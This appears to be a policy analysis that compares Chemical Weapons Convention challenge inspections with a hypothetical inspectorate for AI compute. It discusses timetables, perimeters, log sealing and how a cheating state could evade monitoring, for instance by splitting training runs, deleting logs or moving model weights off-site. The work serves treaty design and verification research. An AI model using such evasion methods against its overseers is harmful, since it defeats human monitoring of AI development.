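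Successful deterrence looks the same as a lack of interest in cheating. The best evidence of deterrence would come from inside a government that had considered a violation, such as minutes showing that officials cancelled a plant because inspectors could reach it, or that they spent heavily on moving and disguising equipment. If states tended to correct their declarations soon after another member hinted that it might request an inspection, that would be weaker evidence, since they might have other reasons to do so.

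Syria may provide records of this kind. In January 2026 its new authorities gave the OPCW 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages, which the organisation's experts have been analysing. The papers may show how officials reasoned, but the threat of a challenge inspection did not make Assad's government give up its hidden programme, though it may have made the programme smaller or harder to run. Syria is also a poor guide to how often deterrence works, because researchers cannot see which other states considered cheating and decided against it.

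The threat of a challenge inspection may also weaken if no state ever requests one. Tucker reported in 2002 that some officials and analysts feared the inspections would lose all political credibility unless a state used them soon. No state had done so by December 2026, 24 years later, and that record could somewhat reassure a government deciding whether to hide a weapons plant.

### Training without a mission

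The OPCW still prepares for a request. In May 2025 it sent 13 inspectors to Slovakia to train with live chemical agents for challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use. Sixteen people attended a workshop on the two procedures in December 2024, and 18 inspectors took a British-sponsored course in diplomatic negotiation, a skill they would need in disputes over access.

Trial inspections provide only limited practice. Tucker noted that those states had run by 2002 used teams of about ten people, while his fictional chemical complex needed 30. The OPCW had about 200 inspectors then and has about 100 now, so a team of 30 would take nearly a third of them. Inspectors normally leave after seven years, so the organisation keeps losing people who know the procedures, although since November 2024 it has been able to rehire some of them.

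Money has become a more urgent problem. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing about €21 million of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). Dallafior told staff that operational activities would pause in December. The United States was also Sudan's leading accuser and wanted Sudan to admit the OPCW. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) warns that the United States has also stopped funding work to find and destroy chemical weapons.

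The same dependence would be dangerous for an AI inspectorate, especially if one or two countries with most of the world's AI chips also funded most of the inspectorate's budget. A reserve fund that members pay into in advance would at least cover the first few inspections after a large contributor stopped paying.

### Letting measurements start an inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has a comparable power. Its Director General can request a special inspection when ordinary inspections leave doubts, even if no state has made an accusation. In early 1993 Director General Hans Blix asked North Korea for access to two sites at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. The agency's samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and American satellite images showed what looked like attempts to disguise waste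 stores.

North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, but inspectors did not get into the two sites, so the request failed to establish how much plutonium North Korea had. The request did turn a technical discrepancy into an open refusal, which the agency's board reported to the UN Security Council. The agency had made the request less than a year after its first inspections in the country, whereas members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have never requested a challenge inspection in nearly three decades.

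An AI agreement could go further and make some inspections automatic. Members would report how their clusters used their chips, devices on site would check the reports, and too many unexplained chip-hours would trigger an inspection. For the example cluster, the limit might be 4 million unexplained chip-hours in any 90 days, so its owner would have to account for almost 89 percent of the cluster's chip-hours. That limit is below the 6.9 million chip-hours needed for a forbidden training run, and also below the 4.6 million needed if each chip worked 50 percent faster.

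Such a rule would remove several reasons for holding back. No government would have to accuse State B, reveal a source or risk its reputation on the result. Retaliation would make little sense, because every monitored cluster would face the same limit. A visit that found nothing would be unremarkable if such visits were common.

Inspections of data centers might be too common. If the example cluster's logging system failed for a little over ten days, that alone would leave 4 million chip-hours unexplained. Suppose an agreement covers 400 clusters and checks each one four times a year, for a total of 1,600 checks. If 2 percent of them exceed the limit for innocent reasons, inspectors will have 32 false alarms a year. If two clusters also cheat and exceed the limit, only two of the 34 inspections will find a violation. A small inspectorate would struggle with that workload, and owners would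 have to open their data halls to foreign inspectors because of ordinary faults.

The agreement could reduce the number of visits by giving the owner 48 hours to explain the gap, as long as the owner preserves its records. The inspection should then go ahead unless the inspectorate accepts the explanation. If a political council had to approve each visit, the questions could drag on, as they have over Sudan.

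Cheating would still be possible. State B could split a run of 6.9 million chip-hours equally between two clusters, keeping each below the limit at 3.45 million. The agreement would therefore also need a limit on each country's total, and even that would fail if two countries worked together. Owners could also try to make the devices give false readings. Governments would probably argue most over the size of the limit, since a high one would let them avoid inspections without having to refuse any.

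Automatic triggers also depend on knowing where the chips are. An undeclared data center would have no devices sending reports, so it would not set off a trigger even if it exceeded the limit. An AI agreement would therefore still need to let a single state demand an inspection. In that case, State A would have to make the accusation itself, relying on its satellite images and its whistleblower.

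## From notice to entry: the clock, the perimeter and the exits

At least 12 hours before the inspectors land, the inspected state learns which site they want to see. Part X of the Verification Annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, then sets a deadline for each step between their landing and their entry to the site. A state can keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for five days, but it must open most declared sites in less than two. Either delay would give the owner of an AI cluster ample time to delete its records.

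### The timetable

The table counts hours from notice. It assumes that the inspectors land exactly 12 hours later and that the state uses all the time it has.

| Hours after notice | Undeclared site | Site declared under Articles IV to VI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | State learns the location | State learns the location |
| 12 | Inspectors land | Inspectors land |
| 24 | State must be recording vehicles that leave | State must be recording vehicles that leave |
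| 36 | State must have accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another | Inspectors must be at the perimeter |
| 39 | | Inspectors must have access |
| 48 | Inspectors must be at the perimeter | |
| 120 | Inspectors must have access | |
| 123 | | The 84 hours of inspection run out |
| 204 | The 84 hours of inspection run out | |

The 120 hours for an undeclared site consist of 12 hours' notice, 36 hours to reach the perimeter and 72 hours of negotiation there. The 39 hours for a declared site consist of 12 hours' notice, 24 hours of travel and at most three hours for a briefing and a discussion of the inspection plan.

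The inspection can last 84 hours, or longer if the inspected state agrees. Tucker's workshop report describes this as elapsed clock time, so nights and idle hours count. The treaty's definition, in the OPCW's official text, is slightly more generous because it excludes briefings before and after the work. The period starts when the team gets access to the site and ends when it leaves, so an hour spent looking for the key to a locked room counts, but three days of argument at the fence before entry do not.

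A state can use the full five days even if there is nothing left to negotiate. In Tucker's fictional case, the two sides agree on a perimeter 28 hours after the first inspectors land, and the team arrives near the site five hours later. The host still makes them wait until 108 hours after landing, the last moment the treaty allows. The treaty requires access "as soon as possible", but the US Defense Department considered the 108 hours an absolute right, and others in the debate disagreed. A government may need some of that time to find out who owns the building, get an adequate map and protect trade secrets.

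A firm deadline is still much better than none. Greengarden recounts that on 19 January 2017 the OPCW told Syria it would inspect the Barzah research center ten days later, under an Executive Council decision. Syria asked for a postponement on security grounds, and the inspectors did not get in until 25 February.

An AI cluster can keep computing while inspectors wait to enter. In 120 hours, the example cluster can supply almost 2 million chip-hours, or 28 percent of what a forbidden training run needs. In 39 hours, it can supply only 9 percent. With the 120-hour wait, an owner whose run was about three-quarters finished when notice arrived could complete it and start deleting files before inspectors entered.

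### Why registration saves three days

The faster timetable is possible because the boundary of a declared site is already on file. If the requested perimeter matches the declared one or fits inside it, the declared perimeter becomes final and the two sides don't have to negotiate it.

Some declared sites do not qualify for faster access. For civilian industry, the definition covers Schedule 1 facilities and certain declared plants for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. It excludes factories that make only unlisted chemicals, although states declare many of these too. An AI agreement would also have to decide which registrations should lead to faster access. A register that listed only a company's name and street address would not save much time. The register would need to include a site plan with an agreed perimeter, the gates, the number and type of chips, and every cable that leaves the building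 to make a three-hour briefing realistic.

Most of this information is less sensitive than what inspectors would want to know about a training run, though a government might still hesitate to give rivals a map of its largest clusters. The register would also go out of date as AI companies added halls and replaced chips, so an owner might have to file an update before opening each new hall. A hall opened without an update could fall under the slower timetable.

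States would have an incentive to hide clusters, because registering one means giving up 81 hours of delay. The Convention creates the same incentive. This is tolerable if hiding a site is itself a violation, because the chips that prove it are much harder to remove than files. An accusation against a registered cluster would more likely concern what the chips had computed. That evidence can disappear quickly, so the shorter deadline would apply where inspectors needed it most.

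An agreement could also shorten the wait for unregistered sites. The Convention's 72 hours of negotiation have to suit a large chemical complex or a naval base as well as a single building. For a data hall with one fence and two gates, 24 hours would probably be enough, which would cut the total wait to 72 hours.

### Visas, airports and aircraft

These deadlines only help if inspectors can get into the country. Members of the Convention must give OPCW inspectors visas valid for at least two years. They must also designate points of entry from which a team can reach any site within 12 hours, and provide a standing clearance number for aircraft that the OPCW owns or charters. Many of the 193 members have not done so, according to the OPCW's readiness report of July 2025. The table compares its figures with those in the previous year's report.

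| Arrangement | Members, May 2024 | Members, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year visas issued or promised, or no visa needed | 147 | 144 |
| Points of entry designated | 143 | 142 |
| Permanent flight clearance | 22 | 51 |
| Information on radio frequencies for the team | 84 | 86 |

Flight clearances improved a great deal. Another 15 states renewed theirs every year, and 28 had explained how they would speed up a clearance. The other figures barely changed. In 2025, 51 members still had not designated a point of entry, although every request for a challenge inspection has to name one. Twenty had either not replied about visas or sent information that did not apply to inspectors.

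The OPCW has no aircraft. Tucker reports that it considered buying or chartering planes but found both too expensive, so it planned to rely on commercial flights. In his fictional case, 30 inspectors need four flights over two days. The host refuses to let the first four inspectors leave the airport area until the others arrive with the equipment. The host may also check every instrument against the approved list, which can take four to six hours.

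The rules do limit this kind of stalling. In the fictional case, the clock starts when the first four inspectors land, so the host uses up its own time by waiting for the rest. Under the general rules in the OPCW's text, a state that has received notice of an inspection may not try to remove anyone already named for it. The state may object to individual inspectors at any time, but an objection takes effect only after 30 days.

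Delays before notice do less harm if the requesting state withholds the location until the inspection team has its flights and visas. However, an accused government that has heard of the request could still order every data center in the country to remove evidence from its files.

An AI agreement with few members could avoid most of these problems by making visas, airports and flight clearances a condition of joining. It could also station inspectors permanently in the countries with the largest clusters. Those inspectors could reach a site by car, so the 12 hours' notice would not have to cover a flight.

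### Where to draw the line

The requested perimeter must run at least 10 metres from buildings and at least 10 metres outside any existing security fence it encloses. The inspected state can accept this perimeter or propose an alternative within 24 hours of the inspectors' landing.

Greengarden expects that Syria would have proposed a much narrower perimeter around Barzah. The treaty does not allow this, because an alternative perimeter must include the whole of the requested one. The inspected state can only make the area larger, and it should keep the new line closely related to the old one in at least two of these ways:

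- the alternative area is not significantly larger;
- the new line runs a short, uniform distance from the requested one;
- at least part of the requested perimeter is visible from the new line.

If the two sides have not agreed on a perimeter 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the state's alternative perimeter becomes final. The state must still provide access within the requested perimeter, so it cannot put a building off limits by proposing a larger perimeter around it.

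While inspectors wait to enter, they may work in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter, where they can take air and soil samples and point instruments inward. Tucker notes that a larger perimeter keeps them further from sensitive buildings during this phase. It also gives a cheat more places to hide things, which inspectors without good intelligence would struggle to find. They might accept a poor perimeter anyway, because disputing it delays their entry.

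Suppose the example cluster occupies a 100 by 60 metre hall on a campus with four similar halls, and one fence surrounds all five. State A asks for a line 10 metres from the hall's walls, which encloses just under one hectare. State B proposes the campus fence, which measures 600 by 400 metres and encloses 24 hectares, 25 times as much. Inspectors could fairly object that the area is far larger and that the distance between the two lines is uneven. But the treaty says only that the state "should" meet two of the three criteria, and if State B refuses to move, its line becomes final after three days.

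A thermal camera outside the campus fence might show that the halls are busy, but it could be hard to tell how much of the heat comes from the suspected hall. Trucks for all five halls would use the same gates, so if other companies rent the neighbouring halls, inspectors could ask to search their deliveries as well.

Even the smaller perimeter may be hard to draw. If the next hall is 15 metres away, no line can run between the two and stay 10 metres from both, so State A would have to include that hall even if it does not suspect it. A shared substation or storage building would cause the same problem, because the perimeter must be one continuous line. An AI agreement could relax the 10-metre rule for registered campuses and give each hall its own boundary in the register.

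On a military base, State B would have a stronger reason to propose the outer fence as the perimeter, since inspectors standing 10 metres from the data hall might see aircraft, antennas or troop movements. But the mandate in Tucker's fictional case authorises inspection anywhere inside the final perimeter, even in places the accuser never asked about. If State B moved the line to the outer fence, it would keep foreigners away from its hangars for three days and then have to negotiate over access to them. A government with secrets elsewhere on the base might therefore prefer the tight perimeter, with screens along the road to the hall.

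Greengarden suggests that a requesting state prepare several perimeters in advance, so that the other side can choose one instead of negotiating. For the example cluster, State A could offer one perimeter around the hall and another around the hall and its nearest neighbour. On arrival, the inspectors are entitled to use their own location-finding equipment to confirm that State B has taken them to the correct building, which is useful on a campus of identical warehouses.

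An AI cluster can extend beyond a site's physical perimeter. Its logs may be on machines in another hall, and an engineer in another city may be able to delete them. The description of an AI site would therefore have to cover its network connections as well as its physical boundaries.

### Watching the exits

Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, the inspected state must begin recording every vehicle that leaves the requested perimeter by land, air or water. It can keep traffic logs, film the gates or let some of the inspectors do either. If the state uses all the time available, nobody has to record exits for the first 24 hours after notice.

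For up to another 24 hours, the accused state may be monitoring its own site. The OPCW considers this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility", according to Tucker. His workshop recommended sending an advance team with enough people to watch each entrance, plus one extra person, but the host does not have to let the team go to the site early.

The inspectors take over monitoring of the exits when they reach the perimeter. They identify the vehicle exits, film the traffic and may search departing vehicles, subject to managed access. Monitoring can continue throughout the inspection as long as it does not unreasonably disrupt the site's work.

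Inspectors cannot search people or private cars leaving the site, or anyone or anything entering it. During one trial inspection at a chemical plant, the shift changed and dozens of vehicles left at once. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. That was sensible at a chemical plant, where the evidence might weigh several tonnes, though Tucker points out that documents could still leave in an employee's car.

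AI chips are also fairly easy to control this way. If each of the example cluster's 256 racks weighs 1.5 tonnes and a truck carries 24 tonnes, moving them takes 16 truckloads. Workers would first have to disconnect the power, cooling and network. A prepared owner might get some racks out during the first day, but large trucks would be hard to miss once inspectors are at the gates. Taking the chips out of the servers and moving them in private cars would avoid a search, but would take about 410 trips at 40 chips per car.

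Watching the gates does not stop data from leaving. A model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, which a link carrying 100 gigabits per second can send in 160 seconds. The same link could send the model 540 times in the 24 hours before anyone has to record any vehicles. An employee could also carry the model out on a drive in a coat pocket, and the inspectors would have no right to search the coat.

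If someone copies the weights off the site, the original may still be there as evidence. Deletion is the greater danger to the inspection, and it doesn't require anything to leave the site. At 5 gigabytes per second, overwriting those 2 terabytes takes less than seven minutes. If the owner has encrypted the disks, destroying the key makes everything on them unreadable almost at once.

### How long the evidence lasts

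Chemical residues can outlast any delay the Convention allows. Greengarden cites a forensic team that found traces of sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village in northern Iraq more than four years after aircraft bombed it. A five-day wait at the perimeter would hardly matter in such a case. Chlorine, however, evaporates and disperses so fast that even a prompt team may find nothing.

Evidence at an AI cluster also varies widely in how long it lasts. The times in the table are rough estimates of how long each kind would last if the owner wanted to get rid of it.

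| Evidence | What it could establish | Time needed to remove it | State after 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, substation, cooling plant | The most power the site could use | Months | Intact |
| Chips, racks and cables | How much computation the site could do | Days | Mostly present if someone watches the gates |
| Stored logs and checkpoints | What the chips did, and for how long | Minutes | Present only if the owner keeps them |
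| Chip memory | What the chips are doing now | Seconds | Overwritten many times |

Evidence of what a site could do lasts longer than evidence of how it was used. If State A accuses State B of having an unregistered cluster, the Convention's timetable might be good enough, because most of the chips would still be there on the fifth day. If the accusation is a secret training run between June and August, the inspectors depend on logs that State B has had five days to rewrite.

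Some records are outside the owner's control. The electricity company may have meter readings for the site, and other firms may have records of its network traffic. These records could expose a forged log that showed idle chips during weeks of full power use. They are weaker evidence if the government under suspicion controls those companies too.

### What an AI agreement would have to add

A faster timetable would help only a little, since even 12 hours is far longer than it takes to delete a log. The agreement would have to protect records before inspectors arrived, with some protections in place before anyone made an accusation.

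The owner could seal its logs by regularly computing a hash of them and sending it to the inspectorate. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, and it does not reveal the contents. The owner keeps the logs, and inspectors can later check whether they still match the hashes.

A more ambitious version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with extreme risks from AI. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes devices that hash all the traffic between a cluster's servers and the outside world. The inspectorate stores the hashes and may later demand the data behind a random sample. If the owner can't produce the data, or it doesn't match the hashes, the owner fails the check. Deleting a record would therefore count as evidence of a breach. Cankaya warns, however,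 that a technical fault can also cause a mismatch, and that the parties would need an agreed way to investigate mismatches.

Simple logs would take little storage to seal. If the example cluster saved 100 bytes about each chip every minute, 90 days of records would fill 212 gigabytes, a small part of one disk. Recording all external traffic would take far more, because a single 100-gigabit link at full capacity carries about 97,000 terabytes in 90 days. Cankaya would let the owner either store the traffic or keep the means to reproduce it exactly.

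Cankaya thinks that governments and companies would accept such a system only if it cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. These are targets for a design that nobody has yet deployed. If the example cluster's hardware cost $40,000 per chip, or $655 million in all, the limits would be about $66 million and $6.6 million. Sealing a log also does not prove that it was true when the owner wrote it, so inspectors would need another way to check that.

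From the moment of notice, the owner would have a duty to stop deleting logs and checkpoints, leave the cabling as it is and keep all hardware on site. The duty should also cover the developer's offices and any outside company that stores its data, because people there may be able to delete files remotely. It could start earlier, when the request reaches the council, for every registered cluster in the accused state. That would cover the period before the inspectors name a site, but owners under no suspicion would have to pay for the extra storage.

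The burden on a single site looks bearable. A full checkpoint for a model with one trillion weights, including the extra numbers needed to resume training, might take up 14 terabytes. An owner that saves one every hour and normally keeps only the latest few would accumulate 1,680 terabytes in five days. At $100 per terabyte, storing them would cost $168,000. Broken parts would have to stay in the building, but if 5 percent of the chips failed each year, only about 11 would fail in five days.

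Stopping the cluster altogether would preserve more but cost much more. At $2 per chip-hour, five idle days would cost almost $4 million, a heavy penalty for an owner that may have done nothing wrong. That cost would also give rivals a reason to make false accusations. Saving the contents of every chip's memory at the moment of notice would require over 3,000 terabytes of fast storage, at 192 gigabytes per chip, and the owner would make the copy unsupervised.

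Inspectors are not on site in the first hours after notice, so they must trust the owner to obey a duty to preserve records unless the logs were sealed beforehand. The duty is much stronger when combined with sealed logs, because the owner cannot then rewrite old records unnoticed.

Meters on the site's external network cables could record how much data leaves, just as inspectors at the gates record trucks. The meters would not need to read the data. A sudden transfer of several terabytes right after notice would suggest that the owner was moving a model off-site, perhaps to continue training it on another cluster.

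A strict limit on outgoing traffic would slow the theft or transfer of a model but not prevent it. Suppose the cluster serves text to 100,000 people at once, and each answer uses 500 bytes per second. The limit would have to allow 50 megabytes per second, which is only 0.4 percent of a 100-gigabit link. If the owner stopped serving customers and used the whole allowance for the weights, 2 terabytes could still leave in about 11 hours. The limit would also interrupt any customer who needed to move large files.

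The meters should be fairly cheap if the site has few external cables. Devices that inspect traffic between the chips would reveal more but cost more, since that internal network carries far more data. Baker and colleagues think some of these devices could be added to existing clusters, but that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

Every version depends on physical security, because a hidden cable or an employee with a drive would bypass the meters. Cankaya's design includes continuous monitoring of who enters the data center and which devices they touch, whereas the Convention lets people come and go without inspection. This monitoring could burden a working data center more than the equipment would. Technicians replace faulty parts every week, and each visit would leave a record for a foreign inspectorate, even if no one had ever accused the site of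 anything.

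## Managed access under the Convention

Once inside the perimeter, inspectors must still negotiate how much they may see in each building. Paragraphs 38 to 50 of Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* set the terms of this managed access.

### What each side owes the other

The inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access" that its constitution permits, but it may take necessary measures to protect national security. It may not use either ground to conceal a violation. If it gives inspectors less than full access to a place, activity or information, it must make every reasonable effort to offer another way to clear up the suspicion.

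The inspectors accept limits too. They may collect only relevant facts, and they may not keep material that later proves irrelevant.

Negotiation can begin at the briefing before entry, when the state may point out equipment, documents and areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors then draw up a plan of where they want to go. They must consider any change the state suggests to the plan, but do not have to accept it. The two sides negotiate how far the team may enter each place and what it may do there, including whether it may take samples. They can also agree that the site's own staff will carry out some tasks, such as opening a valve, while inspectors watch.

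Some declared sites have a facility agreement, a standing arrangement between the state and the OPCW on how inspections work there. Inspectors have unimpeded access to these sites within the limits of the agreement, so they only have to negotiate anything beyond those limits.

The inspected state chooses what to hide before anyone else can judge whether it is unrelated to chemical weapons. A secret naval project and a store of nerve agent can look the same under a tarpaulin. Inspectors therefore depend on the state to provide other evidence, but the state only has to make every reasonable effort to do so. It can meet that duty and still leave them unsure.

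### Seven ways to protect a secret

Suppose one state accuses another of making sarin at a pesticide plant with 40 buildings. The company has a secret recipe for a new insecticide, and one of its workshops assembles radar parts for the navy. Paragraph 48 lists seven protective measures, all of which could be useful at the plant, and the accused state may propose others.

Before inspectors enter the offices, staff can remove sensitive papers, such as the insecticide recipe, the customer list and the radar drawings. This takes little effort and is hard to object to, but the same filing cabinets may hold delivery notes for the ingredients of sarin. A British official who spoke at Tucker's workshop advised inspectors to use audit trails to work out what a site is doing, which is hard to do if the host has removed many of the records. Inspectors can reasonably ask for particular documents back,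 with the recipe or the customer's name blacked out.

Staff can also cover displays, stores and equipment. At the pesticide works, they might cover a wall chart of production targets, shelves of finished radar parts and a filter the company designed. A cover could also hide chemical agent. Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law, notes in Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) that the treaty's negotiators reportedly regarded about one tonne of agent as militarily significant. A tonne of sarin takes up roughly 920 litres and would fit in five 200-litre drums, so a tarpaulin over two pallets would be enough to hide it.

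The treaty lists covering computers and electronic systems as a separate measure. The navy's test equipment might reveal how the radar works to anyone who recognised the parts. Covering it hides very little that the inspectors need to see, because sarin isn't made in electronic equipment. At an AI data center, however, the electronics themselves would be under suspicion.

The state may log off computers and switch off instruments that display data. A control room typically shows the temperature, pressure and flow in each reactor, and a good chemist could work out much of the insecticide recipe from those readings. With the screens off, inspectors can still follow the pipes and examine the vessels and ventilation. Making sarin involves very corrosive and poisonous chemicals, so corrosion-resistant vessels and powerful air extraction are useful clues, though a pesticide plant may legitimately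 need both.

When inspectors take samples, the state may limit the analysis to testing for chemicals on the Convention's three schedules or the substances those chemicals break down into. The inspectors would then learn that a wipe from a reactor contained no sarin without learning what it did contain.

The state may also use "random selective access", in which the inspectors choose a set number or percentage of the buildings to enter. The same method works inside a building, for example with drums in a warehouse. The name is slightly misleading, because the inspectors choose and need not choose at random. If they do, and they may enter ten of the 40 buildings, then:

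- they have a 25 percent chance of entering the right building if only one contains evidence;
- the chance rises to about 59 percent if three buildings contain evidence;
- in a warehouse of 200 drums of which ten hold sarin, opening 20 drums gives them about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one.

Random choice is therefore poor at finding a single hidden laboratory but better at finding a large programme. A good tip from the requesting state would improve the odds far more than inspecting a few extra buildings. Random choice does put some pressure on a cheating state, which has to prepare every building because it cannot know which ones the inspectors will pick.

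In exceptional cases, the state may admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site. One of the team's chemists might enter the radar workshop while the others waited outside. The chemist should quickly see whether the room has the drains, vessels and air extraction that sarin production needs. However, the rest of the team would have to rely on the chemist's observations, and no colleague could confirm them if the host later disputed them.

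### Showing that the hidden thing is innocent

The duty to remove doubt applies to every object, building, container or vehicle that the inspectors could not fully examine. Paragraph 50 suggests two ways to do it. The state may partly lift a cover, or it may let inspectors look into a closed room from the doorway. It may also use "other methods", which leaves plenty of room for invention. At the pesticide works, the offers might look like this:

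| What the state hides | What it could offer instead | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Radar parts under a cover | A lifted corner that shows circuit boards | What is under the rest of the cover |
| The radar workshop | A view from the doorway | The contents of cupboards and side rooms |
| Purchase records | Copies with customers and prices blacked out | Whether the company kept a second set of books |
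| Reactor readings | A wipe from inside the reactor, tested for listed chemicals | Whether the reactor made a chemical that is not on the list |

The host decides which corner of the cover to lift and which records to copy, so a cheat could prepare both. A wipe sample from the reactor is more difficult to prepare for. Asada cites experts who think modern equipment could find traces of a chemical agent in the vessel that made it, even after extensive cleaning. If they are right, he argues, much depends on whether inspectors can reach that vessel. A host that lets them wipe every reactor on the site can keep its recipe, customers and radar secret and still give them their best evidence. If it refuses, a tour of the offices is a poor substitute.

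The inspectors must work in the least intrusive way that lets them do their job effectively and on time. Wherever possible, they start with the least intrusive procedure they find acceptable and go further only as they think necessary. In the radar workshop, they might ask what the room is for, then compare its floor plan with its outside walls, look in from the doorway, ask the host to lift a cover, and finally ask for a wipe sample from the drain.

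A host could use this rule to waste time. Even working around the clock, a team that stays together has just over two hours per building within the 84-hour limit. If the host argues over every step, the team may run out of time before getting past the doorways. But the treaty lets the inspectors judge which procedures are acceptable and when to go further, so they can skip a mild method that would reveal nothing. The British advice in Tucker's report was to rank the targets and inspect only the areas of concern.

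### Testing only for listed chemicals

Restricted sampling is the most precise of the seven measures, because inspectors learn the answer to their question and very little else. The OPCW's main instrument for it combines a gas chromatograph with a mass spectrometer. Gregg (2014), then head of the OPCW's laboratory, describes how it works in *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

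1. The instrument takes in about a microlitre of the prepared sample, a thousandth of a millilitre.
2. The gas chromatograph separates the mixture. The sample travels through a long, thin tube as a vapour, and different chemicals come out at different times.
3. The mass spectrometer breaks each chemical into electrically charged fragments and records their masses. The resulting pattern, or spectrum, works like a fingerprint.
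4. Software compares each spectrum with a library of known chemicals and scores the match out of 100.

The method can tell very similar chemicals apart. Gregg gives the example of two nerve agents from the V-agent family whose spectra have the same main peaks and differ only in small ones. The software matched each to its own library entry with a score of 97.

In restricted mode, the software protects the company by searching only the OPCW's own library, which covered about 5,000 chemicals in 2014, and displaying only the matches. Ordinary commercial libraries would help a chemist identify many of the compounds in the sample. If a wipe from the insecticide reactor contains 30 compounds and none of them is in the OPCW library, the screen shows no match. If one is sarin and the other 29 aren't in the library, the screen shows only sarin.

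The instrument still separates and measures all 30. The Arms Control Association's *Recharging the Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that the inspectors' equipment was deliberately "blinded" because it could identify every compound in a sample. The company's secret is therefore safe only if the software works as the OPCW says and nobody leaves with the raw measurements. The US standards agency NIST developed the software for the OPCW, so a host that distrusts the United States might want its own experts to examine it.

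Physical samples let both sides check the result. The OPCW divides each sample into eight portions. The inspected state receives one, the inspectors use two on site, and the other five remain available for laboratories elsewhere. If the Director-General approves further analysis, at least two independent laboratories test the sample. In a routine inspection, the plant's staff collect the samples, but Gregg notes that OPCW inspectors would collect them in a challenge inspection.

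Sampling has also been used in practice, unlike challenge inspections. By July 2014 the OPCW had carried out 68 sampling missions at plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals, and some companies insisted on restricted mode. Nobody had accused those companies of anything, so they had little reason to obstruct the inspectors.

### What a restricted test can miss

The clearest gap concerns unscheduled chemicals, such as chlorine. A test limited to scheduled chemicals would not report chlorine, so it would be much more useful for investigating an accusation about sarin. According to Thakur and Haru, the OPCW's scientific advisers recommended adding to the library some unscheduled chemicals that could be used in warfare. A larger library would not be enough, because the treaty allows the host to limit the analysis to scheduled chemicals.

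The OPCW acknowledges that a site could also be making a scheduled chemical that is missing from the library, because some schedule entries cover whole families of related compounds. In restricted mode, the inspectors would see no match and might never learn that an unfamiliar compound was there.

Gregg notes that the instrument cannot analyse ricin or saxitoxin, two natural toxins on Schedule 1. Inspectors need a separate test kit for each, which works rather like a pregnancy test and takes about 20 minutes.

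Nerve agents react quickly with their surroundings, so inspectors are more likely to find their degradation products than the agents themselves. *Analysis of Organophosphorus-Based Nerve Agent Degradation Products by Gas Chromatography-Mass Spectrometry (GC-MS)* explains that some of these products are hard to detect unless a chemist first converts them into a more suitable form. An inspector who skips that step could miss the traces of a nerve agent in a contaminated reactor.

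The need for a restricted mode also limits the choice of tools. The main instrument is bulky and slow to set up. Inspectors have faster, portable devices, but Gregg lists several with no restricted mode, including a mobile version of the main instrument. A host with trade secrets could reasonably object to the devices without one, and inspectors would then lose part of their 84 hours to setting up the main instrument.

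A match can also be misleading. The OPCW describes false positives as one of its biggest challenges, because impurities from an ordinary industrial process can resemble a scheduled chemical. Smithson points out that even with a correct match, inspectors may not know whether they have found a weapon agent or only an ingredient for one. A full laboratory analysis could settle that and also identify a scheduled chemical that the library search had missed.

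Laboratory analysis takes longer than the inspection, however. After the sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, investigators collected their last samples on 29 August. Although the case was urgent, four laboratories sent their preliminary results only between 8 and 10 September. A challenge inspection team would probably have left the site long before such results came back. The host would also have to let the samples leave the country, which some national laws forbid.

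### How the compromise came about

Managed access grew out of a demand for unlimited inspections. The United Kingdom's *Verification and Compliance* (1984), submitted to the negotiators in Geneva that February, argued that routine inspections of declared sites might not reveal every violation and that the treaty also needed challenge inspections. Two months later, the United States presented a draft treaty that proposed inspections at any time and any place.

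The concept the negotiators went on to discuss came largely from a British proposal of 1986, according to *Disarmament policy* in Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament. Under it, a state that could not give full access for security reasons would have had to offer alternative measures. The final treaty keeps this idea as a duty to clear up the suspicion by other means.

As long as the Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections, Western governments could demand them without much risk of having to undergo them. That changed in August 1987, when the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted mandatory challenge inspections. Western armed forces now had to think about foreign inspectors in their own weapons laboratories and intelligence stations. By 1991 the United States had retreated from its original demand and, with Britain, Australia and Japan, proposed a system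 in which the inspected state could negotiate the perimeter and access inside it.

Asada sees the final text as a balance between these conflicting interests. In principle, unlimited access would be the best way to verify a treaty, but he thinks a state should also be able to protect business and security information unrelated to the treaty, and he does not expect any arms control treaty to achieve complete verification. This fairly describes how the compromise came about, but it does not show that the balance is right. That depends on whether inspectors could still catch a violation after the host had covered everything it was entitled to cover.

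### What practice inspections taught

Britain held practice inspections at its own sites to see whether it could demonstrate compliance with a future treaty while protecting its security interests, particularly at sensitive sites. A minister told Parliament in June 1989 that a programme of trial inspections at military sites was under way (Hansard, 1989). By November 1990, Britain had completed six practice challenge inspections at government-owned sites over two years (Hansard, 1990). It presented the results in Geneva in *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), more than two years before the treaty opened for signature.

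John Walker of the British Foreign Office later summarised the lessons of such trials for Tucker's workshop. The most important was that, with careful preparation, a host can give some form of access to any building, however sensitive. This supports the treaty's basic assumption, since managed access would fail if some buildings had to stay completely closed.

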